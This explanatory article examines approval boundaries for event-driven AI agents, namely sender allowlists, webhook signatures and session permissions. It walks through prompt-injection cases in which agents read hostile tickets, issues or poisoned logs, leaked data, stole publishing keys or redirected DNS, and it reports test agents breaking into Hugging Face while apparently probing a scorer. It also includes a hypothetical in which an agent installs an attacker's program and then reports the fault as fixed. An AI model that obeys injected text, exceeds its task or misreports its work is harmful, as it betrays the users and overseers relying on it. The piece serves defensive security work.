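# Approval boundaries for event-driven AI agents: sender allowlists, session limits and approval steps

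## How outside events enter a running agent session

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. The tools read files, execute commands, send messages or change server settings, and the software around the model carries out its tool calls. In the simplest setup, a person types a request, watches the agent work and reads the result. An event-driven agent also starts work when something happens elsewhere, such as a customer filing a ticket, a colleague writing in a chat or a build failing. An event is any message, ticket, alert or webhook (an automatic request from one web service to another) that reaches the agent from outside without its user typing it in.

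Some outside events now arrive in an agent session that is already running. A session is one continuous run of an agent, with its own context (the text given to the model), tools and permissions. The user granted those permissions for work they had in mind, but the event may come from someone they don't know. An approval boundary is any control that limits what the agent can do with those permissions in response to the event. It can be a list of accepted senders, a cap on what the session may do, a person who confirms each step, or a rule based on where data came from. Most practitioners use several of these at once, but they disagree about which to rely on most.

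### Four ways for work to arrive

An agent that only answers typed requests may still read outside text, such as a web page or a stranger's file. But the user chose the task and when to start it, and is usually there to see what happens.

A polling agent checks for new events on a timer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, has this built in. A user can tell it to repeat a prompt every twenty minutes, for example to check on a deployment, for as long as the session stays open. The timer fires only between turns, where a turn is one stretch of model work from input to final answer. If Claude is busy when a check is due, the check waits, and three missed checks produce only one late run. A repeating task deletes itself after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Every run starts from a prompt the user wrote. Polling can delay the response to an event,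 since a failure one minute after a check goes unnoticed until the next check.

Other agents start a new session for each event. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes a routine as a saved prompt with a set of code repositories and links to services such as Slack. It runs on Anthropic's servers when a schedule, a web request or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub triggers it. Each matching GitHub event starts a separate session, so two updates to the same pull request (a proposed change to a code base) produce two sessions. A misleading sentence in one update does not carry over into the other session unless the agent fetches it again, but any changes the first session has already made remain. Nobody approves individual steps while a routine runs; the user sets its limits beforehand. By default, Claude can push code only to branches with a reserved prefix, but the routine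 includes every service the user has linked unless they remove it.

An agent can also receive events in a session that is already open. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* says this is useful because a failure report arrives where Claude "already has your files open and remembers what you were debugging". A new session would have to rebuild that context. However, unwanted events also arrive in a session with the same files, history and permissions.

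### From a failed build to a tool call

Claude Code receives such events through channels, a feature that Anthropic still labels a research preview. A channel is a small server program on the user's machine that passes events from one outside service into a session. Claude Code launches the program and communicates with it over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The user has to name each channel when opening the session, and the approved channels accept events only from senders on an allowlist.

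Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes how a build alert enters a Claude Code session. The build service posts one line of text to a port where the channel server listens, reporting that the main branch failed to build and linking to the run. The server copies the line into the content field of a notification, which can also include a metadata field for labels such as the severity or the run number. Claude Code then wraps the text in a tag, with the labels as attributes and the channel server's name as the source, and places it in the model's context. The person at the terminal sees a one-line summary. Claude then starts, in Anthropic's words, "reading files, running commands, or whatever the message calls for".

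The Telegram and Discord channels poll the platform for new messages, so the user doesn't have to open a port to the internet. They also give Claude a reply tool. The terminal shows the incoming message and a confirmation that Claude sent a reply, but the text of the reply appears only on the chat platform. When a tool call needs permission, the session pauses until someone responds, and some channels can forward the request to a phone.

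The tag records which channel a piece of text came through, but not whether the model should do what the text asks. The right response varies, because a user who messages Claude from a phone wants Claude to do what the message says, while a user whose error tracker forwards a log wants Claude to read the log and think about it. Each channel can supply short written instructions on what to expect and whether to reply. The model applies these instructions, which are more text in its context.

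### What happens while the agent is busy

Language-model agents read, think, call a tool and read again. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues point out in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) that these agents are not naturally asynchronous, because they are trained on turn-based interaction. An event that arrives mid-turn therefore has to be held until the agent can read it, and how Claude Code holds it affects safety.

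Claude Code does not acknowledge events. The channel server's call succeeds once the message is written to the connection, whether or not Claude processes it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code drops the event and returns no error if the session has not loaded the channel or the organisation's policy blocks it. A monitoring system can therefore record an alarm as sent when no model has received it, and a team that has replaced its pager with the agent would not be alerted to the outage. Anthropic advises developers who need confirmation to track events in the channel server and give Claude a tool for reporting back. This helps with lost messages but less with manipulated ones, since the model that read the event also writes the report.

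Events wait in order of arrival, so the agent learns that a build failed before it learns that the build recovered. However, this order ignores urgency and trust. If someone sends a chat message asking the agent to stop, the model does not receive it until the next turn, and the command they wanted to stop may have run by then. An alert can also go out of date in the queue, so that the agent starts repairing a fault that its own earlier work has already fixed.

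If several events arrive while Claude is busy, Claude receives them together and handles them as a group. For example, if an engineer's request to restart a service and a stranger's ticket about the same service both arrive during one long turn, Claude reads both before planning its response. Tags still separate the two texts, but both may influence the next command, and a plain log of tool calls will not show which event prompted it. Anthropic recommends separate sessions for processing independent streams at the same time. Separate sessions would also keep the stranger's ticket out of the context in which Claude handles the engineer's request.

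### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that receives outside events, as a Claude Code session with channels does, but it normally stays on and waits for them. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, first published it in November 2025 under another name, and by May 2026 it had passed 360,000 stars on GitHub (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*). It takes messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and other services, and it can work with the user's files, shell, e-mail and calendar. Claude Code receives events only while a session is open, so a user who wants it available at all hours has to keep a session running in the background.

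Pirch and colleagues reduce the design to a loop. The agent waits for an event, which may be a message, a webhook or a timer, and a gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The software gathers the agent's identity, relevant memory, tool descriptions and session history into a system prompt, the standing text that frames the model's task. It then puts the event where a user's typed prompt would go. The model produces a step, the software runs any tool call in that step and appends the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the step limit runs out. In all four OpenClaw-style agents they examined, trusted and untrusted data share one context. They excluded coding agents such as Claude Code, reasoning that vendors control those more tightly, so the finding may not apply to them. Even so, when a batch of channel events enters a single turn, trusted and untrusted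 data also share one context.

Unlike Claude Code's queue, OpenClaw's adds a new message to the turn in progress by default, after the running tools finish and before the model's next decision. This lets an urgent correction arrive sooner, but the turn keeps the permissions of the person who started it. OpenClaw's *Command queue* gives the example of Bob influencing actions in Alice's turn that rely on permissions she has and he lacks. Labels identify each message's sender to the model, but OpenClaw does not separate the messages or adjust the turn's tool policy by sender. If an administrator turns this sharing off, another person's message waits for its own turn, which runs under that person's identity and permissions.

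The queue also holds at most twenty messages per session by default. When it overflows, OpenClaw drops the oldest messages and keeps short summaries of them. A burst of trivial messages can therefore replace an earlier, detailed instruction with a summary before the model reads it.

### Injection, deputies and privilege

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow the text's author instead of its user. For example, a support ticket might complain about a bill and then tell the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. This works because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of input. Anthropic says of its own feature that "an ungated channel is a prompt injection vector." Web pages and documents can carry injected text too, but the agent has to go and read them, whereas a channel delivers the text to the agent.

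A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who could not write to that file directly gave its name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. An agent that obeys instructions injected into a ticket misuses its authority in the same way. In OpenClaw's shared turns, Bob doesn't need to trick the agent, because the default setting lets him steer work that runs on Alice's permissions.

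Least privilege, a design principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Pirch and colleagues apply it to agents. In their example, a weather skill, which is an add-on for forecasts, should have no access to private e-mail. Least privilege reduces what an attacker gains by fooling a deputy, though it doesn't make the deputy harder to fool.

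### Sender and author

The sender of an event is the account or system that delivers it, and the author is whoever wrote the text inside. In a direct chat message they are usually the same person, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

An approved sender can deliver text that someone else wrote. Suppose a company accepts code from outside contributors, and a stranger proposes a change with a commit message, the short note that goes with a change to the code. The build server tests the change, the test fails, and the server sends the agent an alert that quotes the note. The server is on the list of accepted senders, has proved its identity and has not been broken into, but the alert still brings the stranger's text to the model.

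Claude Code's tag identifies the channel server as the source, and the metadata can include a sender's name. An author's name appears only if the channel's developer identifies the author and adds the name. Some services supply it. For example, Anthropic's routines let a user filter pull requests by the GitHub username of the person who opened them, which is a separate field from the title and description. A forwarded e-mail thread, or an error log that repeats what a visitor typed into a form, has several authors, and often no field lists them.

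### An operations agent at a small company

A small software company might run one operations agent in one open session. The agent has root access (unrestricted administrator control) to the company's servers. It receives events from a public support desk, the build server and the engineer on call.

| Event | Sender | Possible authors | What the company wants from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | The ticket system | Anyone who fills in the public form | Match the complaint to the server logs and draft an answer |
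| Build alert | The build server | The build software, employees, outside contributors whose notes it quotes | Find out why the build failed and repair it |
| Chat message | The on-call engineer's account | The engineer, and anyone whose text the engineer pastes in | Carry out the request |

When one session receives several streams of events, the agent can use them together. For example, a customer reports that the login page shows an error. The agent, which still has a build alert from ten minutes earlier in its context, finds the faulty release in the logs and tells the engineer, who asks by phone to restore the previous version. If each stream had its own session, the three sessions would have to pass all this information between them.

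People take four positions on where this company should place its main boundary. Some would place it at the sender, so that the agent receives messages only from identities on a company list. Others would place it at the session, which could do no more than its task needs, whoever writes to it. A third group would have a person approve each consequential action, meaning one whose effect reaches outside the session, persists after it or is hard to undo. The fourth group would use provenance, the record of which sources contributed to a piece of data or an action, to restrict what the agent may do with anything that draws on untrusted text.

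## Why ticket access combined with root rights is dangerous

The small company's operations agent reads tickets from a public form and has root rights on the company's servers, so a stranger's text can influence an account that may run any command. If the agent could only write draft answers, a hostile ticket could at worst produce a bad draft. If it kept its root rights but never read anything an outsider wrote, it could still make mistakes, as any administrator can, but a ticket couldn't influence it.

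The agent can't skip hostile tickets, because it has to read a ticket to find out what is in it. It also can't ignore every request in a ticket, because the company wants it to help with reasonable ones, such as a customer's request to restore a deleted file. As an essay published by O'Reilly points out, nothing separates instructions from data in a model's input the way hardware separates an operating system's core from the programs that run on it.

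The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to possibly malicious instructions and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta". *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) applies the term to an agent that reads support tickets. The public form exposes the operations agent to such instructions, and root rights let it read any file on a server and usually open a connection to another machine. Root rights also allow damage beyond data theft, such as deleting backups.

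The company's expected loss depends on how many hostile tickets arrive, how often the agent follows one, and how much damage it can do when it does. Strangers can file as many tickets as they like with almost no effort. If each hostile ticket had a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a text once will probably refuse the same text again, but the attacker can reword it. A low success rate therefore protects the company less than it seems to, and if the agent has root rights, the company can lose everything on its servers to a single successful ticket.

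### One hostile ticket

Suppose a stranger uses the ticket form to report that the login page is broken, and includes a fake diagnostic report that recommends a repair. The ticket reaches the agent because the ticket system is on the company's sender allowlist. The agent checks the login service's logs and finds a few real errors, as it would on almost any busy server. The fake report seems to explain them, so the agent carries out the repair, which installs a program the stranger wrote.

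The operating system confirms that the command came from an account with root rights and runs it. The stranger's program copies the customer database and the keys to the company's cloud services, and creates an administrator account for later use. The agent drafts a reply to the ticket and tells the on-call engineer that it has fixed the login fault. Closing the session doesn't undo any of this. The company has to replace every key and rebuild its servers, because an intruder with root rights could have changed anything on them, including the logs that would show what happened.

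Suppose the agent has read-only access. It can open the logs and the database, but it can't change a file, restart a service or install a program. The agent still acts on the false report, but the operating system blocks the repair command. The stranger can still ask for data. If the agent sends its own answers, that data can leave the company in the reply to the ticket. An employee who checks each draft might notice a customer list in it. A leaked cloud key would let the stranger make changes without the agent. The false report may also convince the engineer, who has the rights to carry out the repair.

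Suppose instead that the agent keeps its root rights but no longer receives public tickets. The stranger's complaint now waits for a support employee, but outsiders' text can still reach the agent through build alerts, chat messages and server logs, which may record what visitors typed into the login page. These routes take more knowledge to exploit than a public form, so the company should see fewer attempts, but a successful one does as much damage as before. An honest mistake by the agent can also do that much damage.

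Read-only access therefore reduces the damage from each successful attack, and closing the form reduces the number of attempts. The company could also choose a middle option, such as a credential that only lets the agent restart one service.

### Support tickets that exposed private data

In the summer of 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on Cursor, a coding agent built into an editor, using a database hosted by Supabase. In the scenario that Willison quotes, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database with a credential that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see. One of the customer messages contains instructions, and Cursor follows them, fetching private data and writing it into a field that the attacker can read.

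Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes part of this account. It notes that no customer had reported such a leak and that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connection does not bypass row-level security, but concedes that the connection in the demonstration had higher privileges. The two accounts are compatible, because the database applied its rules correctly and the rules did not cover that credential. The article describes an initial urge to dispute the set-up, but accepts that many people who build software with AI have no separate test environment and work directly on live databases.

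By September 2025, Supabase offered a read-only mode and settings that limit queries to one project or restrict which tools the model can use. It had also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase says these warnings and classifiers reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Read-only mode would have blocked the route in the demonstration, where Cursor had to write the stolen data back into the database. Supabase still regards prompt injection as the main concern in that mode, since the agent may have other ways to reveal what it reads. Its strongest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, but the small company cannot follow this if it wants the agent to repair live servers.

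Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on a service desk in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. An outsider submitted a ticket through Atlassian's help-desk product, and a support engineer processed it with an AI tool that acted with the engineer's permissions. The tool collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could see it. The outsider never connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The engineer's tool was a confused deputy that did not separate the ticket's text from the engineer's authority.

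Waizel and colleagues report no change by Atlassian and describe the weakness as a pattern not specific to one vendor. Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks in a note to customers about MCP. The pattern also applies to coding agents. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that text injected through a connection to Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, could compromise Cursor (Snyk, 2025).

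Hostile text can sit in a database for a long time before an agent reads it. In September 2025, researchers at Noma disclosed a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform that attackers could exploit by submitting text through a public sales enquiry form. According to the O'Reilly essay, the text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent then sent customer records to a domain that Salesforce still listed as trusted, although its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. In each of these support and sales demonstrations, an employee had to prompt the agent before the attack could start. An event-driven agent starts work when the ticket arrives, so the attacker also controls when the attack starts.

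### Cline's issue tracker

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, caused real but limited damage. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated workflow in which Claude sorted incoming GitHub issues, the public bug reports and feature requests. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it. The workflow's GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to issues, but it shared a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the nightly release job, which had the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting session could leave altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to run them and steal the keys.

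In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) recounts that he reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. In his tests on a copy of the repository, Claude followed the injected instruction every time. He tried to reach Cline several more times, got no substantive answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within thirty minutes and started replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, so the exposed token stayed active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

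Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way for the thief to have got in, but he couldn't confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* claims that the thief found Khan's test code before he published his findings and used the same injection. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start it. However, the thief could have used the same token to publish malware.

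Cline has since withdrawn the AI workflow, and any replacement will be read-only with no shell. Cline also stopped using the shared cache in jobs that handle publishing keys and replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to its source code. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

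Cline's workflow started a new session for each issue, but this did not help because the session and the release job shared files. An attacker could also reach more through the shell than the workflow's list of permissions showed. The attacker still needed several steps to get from the issue to the publishing keys. An attacker would need only one step to reach the small company's valuable data, because the company's agent has root rights on the servers that store it.

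### Logs that outsiders can write to

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the start-up Tenet presented attacks that need no ticket. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one that goes through the firewall of Cloudflare, which routes and protects web traffic. The firewall blocks a malicious request and copies it word for word into a log. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the attacker's text. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent then pointed the company's DNS settings, which direct web and e-mail traffic, to the attacker's domain and reported the problem as resolved.

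The agent could do this because one Cloudflare connection let it read the logs and another let it change settings, according to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model.

Tenet also attacked two monitoring services. Datadog's customers often leave a key in the public code of their websites, and an outsider can use it to submit a false alert. In the test, Claude Code read such an alert, ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials. At Sentry, an error-tracking service, the company's own AI agent read a false error report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. A coding agent that trusted Sentry's agent then ran the fix, which no longer showed any sign of coming from the attacker.

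Tenet notified the three companies in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Deeba's *Agentjacking* reports that after an earlier version of the Sentry attack, Sentry added a filter that blocked the specific text from Tenet's test. Tenet says the companies fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge they can't close the general weakness at their end. This is plausible, because firewall logs would be less useful to investigators without the attacker's text.

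IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) places responsibility on the companies that run agents. It recommends that they keep agents that read logs and alerts read-only, give each one its own identity with minimal access, and require a person to approve high-impact infrastructure changes.

Tenet sells protection against such attacks, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for security teams, recommends treating raw log content as adversarial input. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster from Salesforce, Seymour notes that attackers write much of what these agents read. If the small company closes its ticket form but lets the agent keep reading the login page's logs, strangers' text can still reach the agent.

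### Damage without injected text

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link a target's account to an e-mail address they controlled. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attackers used it to reset the password, according to Krebs on Security (2026), which cites a video the attackers released. They briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta counted 20,225 accounts and that the attacks began on 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered the problem. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the Nebraska accounts as "potentially" compromised, so the total may include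 some that the attackers never entered.

Krebs on Security describes a bot that attackers tricked, but Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and that separate code failed to check whether the e-mail address belonged to the account. The attackers openly asked for a password reset in a chat that Meta had built for account recovery, without hiding instructions in a document or log, and the system used its authority for people who had no right to the accounts. If Meta is right, preventing the attack required an ownership check outside the model, and a model that never followed injected instructions would not have been enough.

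Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links it had produced and told affected users to change their passwords. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool. The attackers said their method had failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires further proof of identity at login whatever the assistant does.

An agent can also do damage without a message from an outsider. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions by an autonomous agent running ExploitGym, OpenAI's test environment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI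 afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios.

This is an imperfect parallel to the operations agent, which has no reason to practise hacking. OpenAI's agents also had to break into Hugging Face, whereas the company gives its agent root rights from the start. But OpenAI's agents did harm while pursuing a task their own developer had set, and an operations agent could also do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. If an engineer asks it to free disk space, it might delete the only copy of a backup. A sender allowlist would not prevent this, because the request comes from an approved person. Keeping strangers' text out of the session would not prevent it either.

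### Comparing who could write with what the agent could do

| Case | Who could write to the agent | Authority the agent held | Demonstration or real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | A customer filing a support message | A database credential exempt from row-level rules | Demonstration |
| Atlassian | An outsider filing a service-desk ticket | The support engineer's permissions | Demonstration |
| Cline | Any GitHub user | A shell that shared files with the release job | Real theft; the agent was the likely entry point |
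| Cloudflare logs | Anyone whose web request the firewall blocked | Reading logs and changing DNS settings | Demonstration |
| Instagram | Anyone who opened a support chat | Starting password resets | Real attack |
| Hugging Face | No outside attacker | Tools for a hacking test | Real intrusion |

In the five cases with an attacker, outsiders could write to the agent with little or no vetting. The harm varied mainly with what the agent was allowed to do. The database credential led to leaked records, permission to change DNS settings led to a hijacked domain, and the ability to start password resets led to stolen accounts. This fits the O'Reilly essay's argument that the damage comes from the agent's action rather than the injection itself. The essay recommends that ordinary code check each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs.

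None of these agents is known to have held root rights over a company's servers. Fairly narrow authority was enough when it included what the attacker wanted, as with Instagram's password resets. Removing root rights from the operations agent is therefore only a start, and the company also has to ask what a stranger could gain from each remaining permission. The company can hardly answer that question while the agent has root rights, because the possible commands are endless.

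### What case reports leave out

Case reports are usually about failures, and rarely about the thousands of tickets that an agent handled correctly. None of these reports includes the figures needed to estimate how often such attacks succeed in practice: how many agents read outside text while holding similar authority, how many hostile events they receive and how many they act on.

Tenet's 90 per cent figure applies to one set-up, using text Tenet had prepared for it. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet had one AI agent rework an attack each time another agent refused, until the attack succeeded. The rate for a given company could be lower if the attacker knows little about its agent, or higher if the attacker can keep trying.

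Infosecurity Magazine reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the share that use Cloudflare (42 per cent) or Datadog (48 per cent), but many of those companies may never have given an agent write access to either. SC Media reports a more useful count from Tenet, which found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500. Neither figure shows how many organisations were attacked.

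Cato and Tenet sell defences, so they gain customers if readers think the danger is common. Cline, Meta and Supabase have reason to play it down, and they stress the low impact on users, the bug in a separate piece of code and the absence of reported leaks. The account of Cline's flaw is the best supported, because Khan and Cline agree on how it worked even though Khan sharply criticised Cline's response.

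A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. SC Media notes that the security software on employees' machines treats an agent's actions as authorised, so a company may not notice an attack. The O'Reilly essay warns that every uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer. Accidents without an attacker may be the least visible. Meta notified state attorneys general about the Instagram accounts, but if an agent deletes the company's backup, the company may have no duty to tell anyone.

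## First position: decide by who sent the event

A sender allowlist is a list of identities whose events may enter a session. The channel drops every other event before the model reads it. People who make this their main boundary argue that a message can't mislead a model that never reads it, so blocking strangers' messages is safest.

### The case for checking the sender

The check is a few lines of ordinary code. In Anthropic's example, the channel server looks up the sender's ID in a set, and if the ID is missing, the function ends before anything reaches Claude Code. The lookup takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same ID. The result doesn't depend on the message's wording, so a stranger can't get past the check by rewriting a blocked message.

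An allowlist reduces the number of hostile messages that reach the model. If 100 hostile messages each independently have a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Blocking 98 of them cuts that to about 2 per cent, and blocking all of them cuts it to zero, even if the model is easy to fool. A better model lowers each message's chance of success, but nobody can measure that chance for messages that attackers haven't written yet.

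The sender allowlist also protects the command queue. OpenClaw checks the sender before it queues a message, as Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) describe in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, so strangers can't flood the queue and cause it to drop an engineer's instruction. Every accepted message comes from a known account, so the company has someone to ask when a message looks odd.

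### Pairing a chat account with a session

Someone has to put the first identity on the list. Claude Code's Telegram and Discord channels do this by pairing, which adds an account to the list after the user confirms a one-time code inside the session. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. The user creates a bot on the chat platform, gives its token to the channel and starts Claude Code with the channel switched on.
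2. The user sends the bot any message from their own chat account.
3. The bot replies to that account with a pairing code.
4. The user approves the code in the Claude Code session.
5. The channel adds the account's ID to the allowlist, and the user locks the channel so that only listed accounts can send messages.

Adding a sender requires access to both the chat account, where the code appears, and the session, where it is approved, and a stranger is unlikely to have both. A stranger who finds the bot before the user locks the channel may also be able to get a code, but can't approve it. The remaining danger is that the user approves a code they didn't request. The approval also has to come from the person rather than the model, because if a message could persuade Claude to add a sender, the allowlist would be no stronger than Claude's resistance to persuasion.

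The iMessage channel works without codes. When it starts, it reads the user's own addresses from the Messages database and allows messages from them. The user adds other people by handle (a phone number or e-mail address). This is convenient, but phone companies reassign numbers, so the list of handles needs an occasional check.

Once the list is in force, the channel drops messages from anyone else without replying. A stranger doesn't learn whether an agent is listening, and the company doesn't pay for a model to read the message. However, a colleague who isn't on the list gets no error either. An on-call engineer who writes from a new account at night could wait a long time before realising that the agent never received the message. A log of dropped messages, kept outside the session, would help the company notice such cases.

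The check must use the sender's identity, not the chat room's. Suppose the on-call engineer adds the bot to an incident group with thirty members, including two contractors and a supplier's technician. If the channel accepts the group's ID, all thirty can instruct the agent, and so can anyone a member invites later. Anthropic warns developers about this mistake, which is easy to miss in testing because it only shows up in group chats. Some channels also let senders on the allowlist approve the agent's tool calls, which gives them more authority than the right to send messages.

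### Authenticating webhooks and e-mail

Users log in to a chat platform, so a channel can rely on the account ID the platform supplies. A webhook is just a web request, so the receiver has to establish who sent it. A header that names the sender proves little, because whoever writes the request also writes the header. Anthropic's demonstration channel relies on such a header, but it accepts requests only from the same machine, and according to a comment in the code, a real bridge would check the platform's user ID.

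A shared secret is stronger. The company gives the build server a long random string, the server includes it in every request, and the channel rejects requests without it. But anyone who sees one request, for example in a proxy's log, can copy the secret and attach it to their own message.

An HMAC signature (hash-based message authentication code) avoids this, because the secret never leaves the two machines. The sender combines the secret key K with the request body m and runs the result through a hash function H, which turns any input into a short string that changes completely if the input changes at all:

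HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here K is padded to a fixed length, opad and ipad are fixed constants, ⊕ is bitwise XOR and ‖ joins two strings end to end. HMAC-SHA256, a common version, uses the hash function SHA-256. The sender puts the result in a header. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of K and accepts the request only if the two results match. Someone who intercepts the request but doesn't have K can't change the body without invalidating the signature, or sign a new body.

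An attacker who copies a signed request can still send it again. If a signed alert once made the agent restore the previous release, a copy sent a week later might make it do so again. To prevent such a replay, the sender includes the time in the text it signs, and the receiver rejects anything older than a few minutes. The receiver can also store the ID of each recent request and reject copies sent within those few minutes.

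A signature keeps out unauthorized senders only if its key is secret. In Tenet's Datadog attack, the key was in a website's public code, so anyone could use it. Even a valid signature doesn't show who wrote the text inside the request.

E-mail has a similar problem, because the sender's software fills in the "From" line and the basic mail protocol delivers the message without checking it. Mail servers can verify a signature from the sending domain and compare that domain with the one in the "From" line. A match shows that the domain authorised the message, but not which person there wrote it. An agent that takes instructions by e-mail should therefore require this check and match the full address against the allowlist, rather than the display name, since anyone can open a free account under any name.

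### How OpenClaw's sender checks failed

OpenClaw connects to many chat platforms, so it provides plenty of evidence of how sender checks fail. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories (formal vulnerability notices) filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 (25 per cent) concerned channel input, the layer where outside messages enter. Only the gateway, which connects OpenClaw's components, had more (121).

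The researchers closely examined 35 channel advisories, covering 15 platforms. The 35 come from a snapshot taken in February, when the total was 190.

| Type of flaw | Advisories | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist bypass | 13 | OpenClaw matched the list against a name that users can change |
| Webhook authentication failure | 10 | OpenClaw accepted requests without properly checking a signature |
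| Disclosure or injection | 12 | An authenticated channel leaked credentials or passed injected content to the agent |

All 13 bypasses happened because the allowlist matched senders by names that can change. Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change at any time. OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so if a company had listed "alice", another user could get in by taking that display name. On Telegram, if a contractor gives up a username and someone else claims it, a list that contains the username now admits a stranger.

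OpenClaw's developers had chosen to match names because it was convenient. One of their automated tests for Telegram checked that a listed username got through, and since the fix the same test has checked that it is blocked.

The developers fixed this by accepting only permanent IDs assigned by the platform, which mostly meant deleting code. For Telegram, they also added a tool that repairs existing allowlists by looking up the numeric ID behind each username. The tool can only find the account that currently holds the username. If a stranger had already taken over the username, the repair would make that stranger's access permanent, so a company should check the converted list by hand.

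Many of the webhook failures came from deliberate exceptions. OpenClaw skipped the signature check for some requests that seemed to come from the same machine or through a trusted proxy. This is risky because a proxy forwards outside requests, which can then look local to the program behind it. The exception for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, was an option documented as "less secure". The fixes removed such exceptions and required the HMAC-SHA256 check for every request.

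The other 12 advisories describe flaws that a correct sender check would not prevent. In one, OpenClaw wrote Telegram bot tokens into its debugging log. In another, it forwarded the content of Slack events to the agent unfiltered, so an authenticated event could carry injected text.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three types of flaw to the lack of shared code. Each platform's adapter had its own identity and signature checks, and developers working separately made the same mistakes. The researchers argue that one shared identity function would have prevented all 13 bypasses. This is convincing, since the platforms' own documentation distinguishes permanent IDs from changeable names. But the paper also calls changeable identity fields the single recurring cause of the channel advisories in general, which goes beyond the evidence. Those fields explain 13 of the 35 advisories the researchers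 examined closely, and the paper gives no such breakdown for the 84 that came later.

The totals also depend on how hard people looked for flaws. OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted security researchers before the project had a mature process for handling their reports, and the first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. A less popular agent with the same flaws might have no advisories. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws attackers exploited. Only 11 advisories in the same corpus concern the agent's context window, where prompt injection takes effect. This is probably because researchers file advisories for faults that a developer can fix in code, and a model's tendency to follow the wrong text is hard to fix that way.

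The study is mixed evidence for the first position. The bypasses and webhook failures, 23 of the 35, were ordinary bugs with standard fixes, and nobody has a comparable fix for a model that is easily deceived. But the argument that the check is simple depends on developers checking the right field, since code that checks the wrong one will give wrong answers just as consistently.

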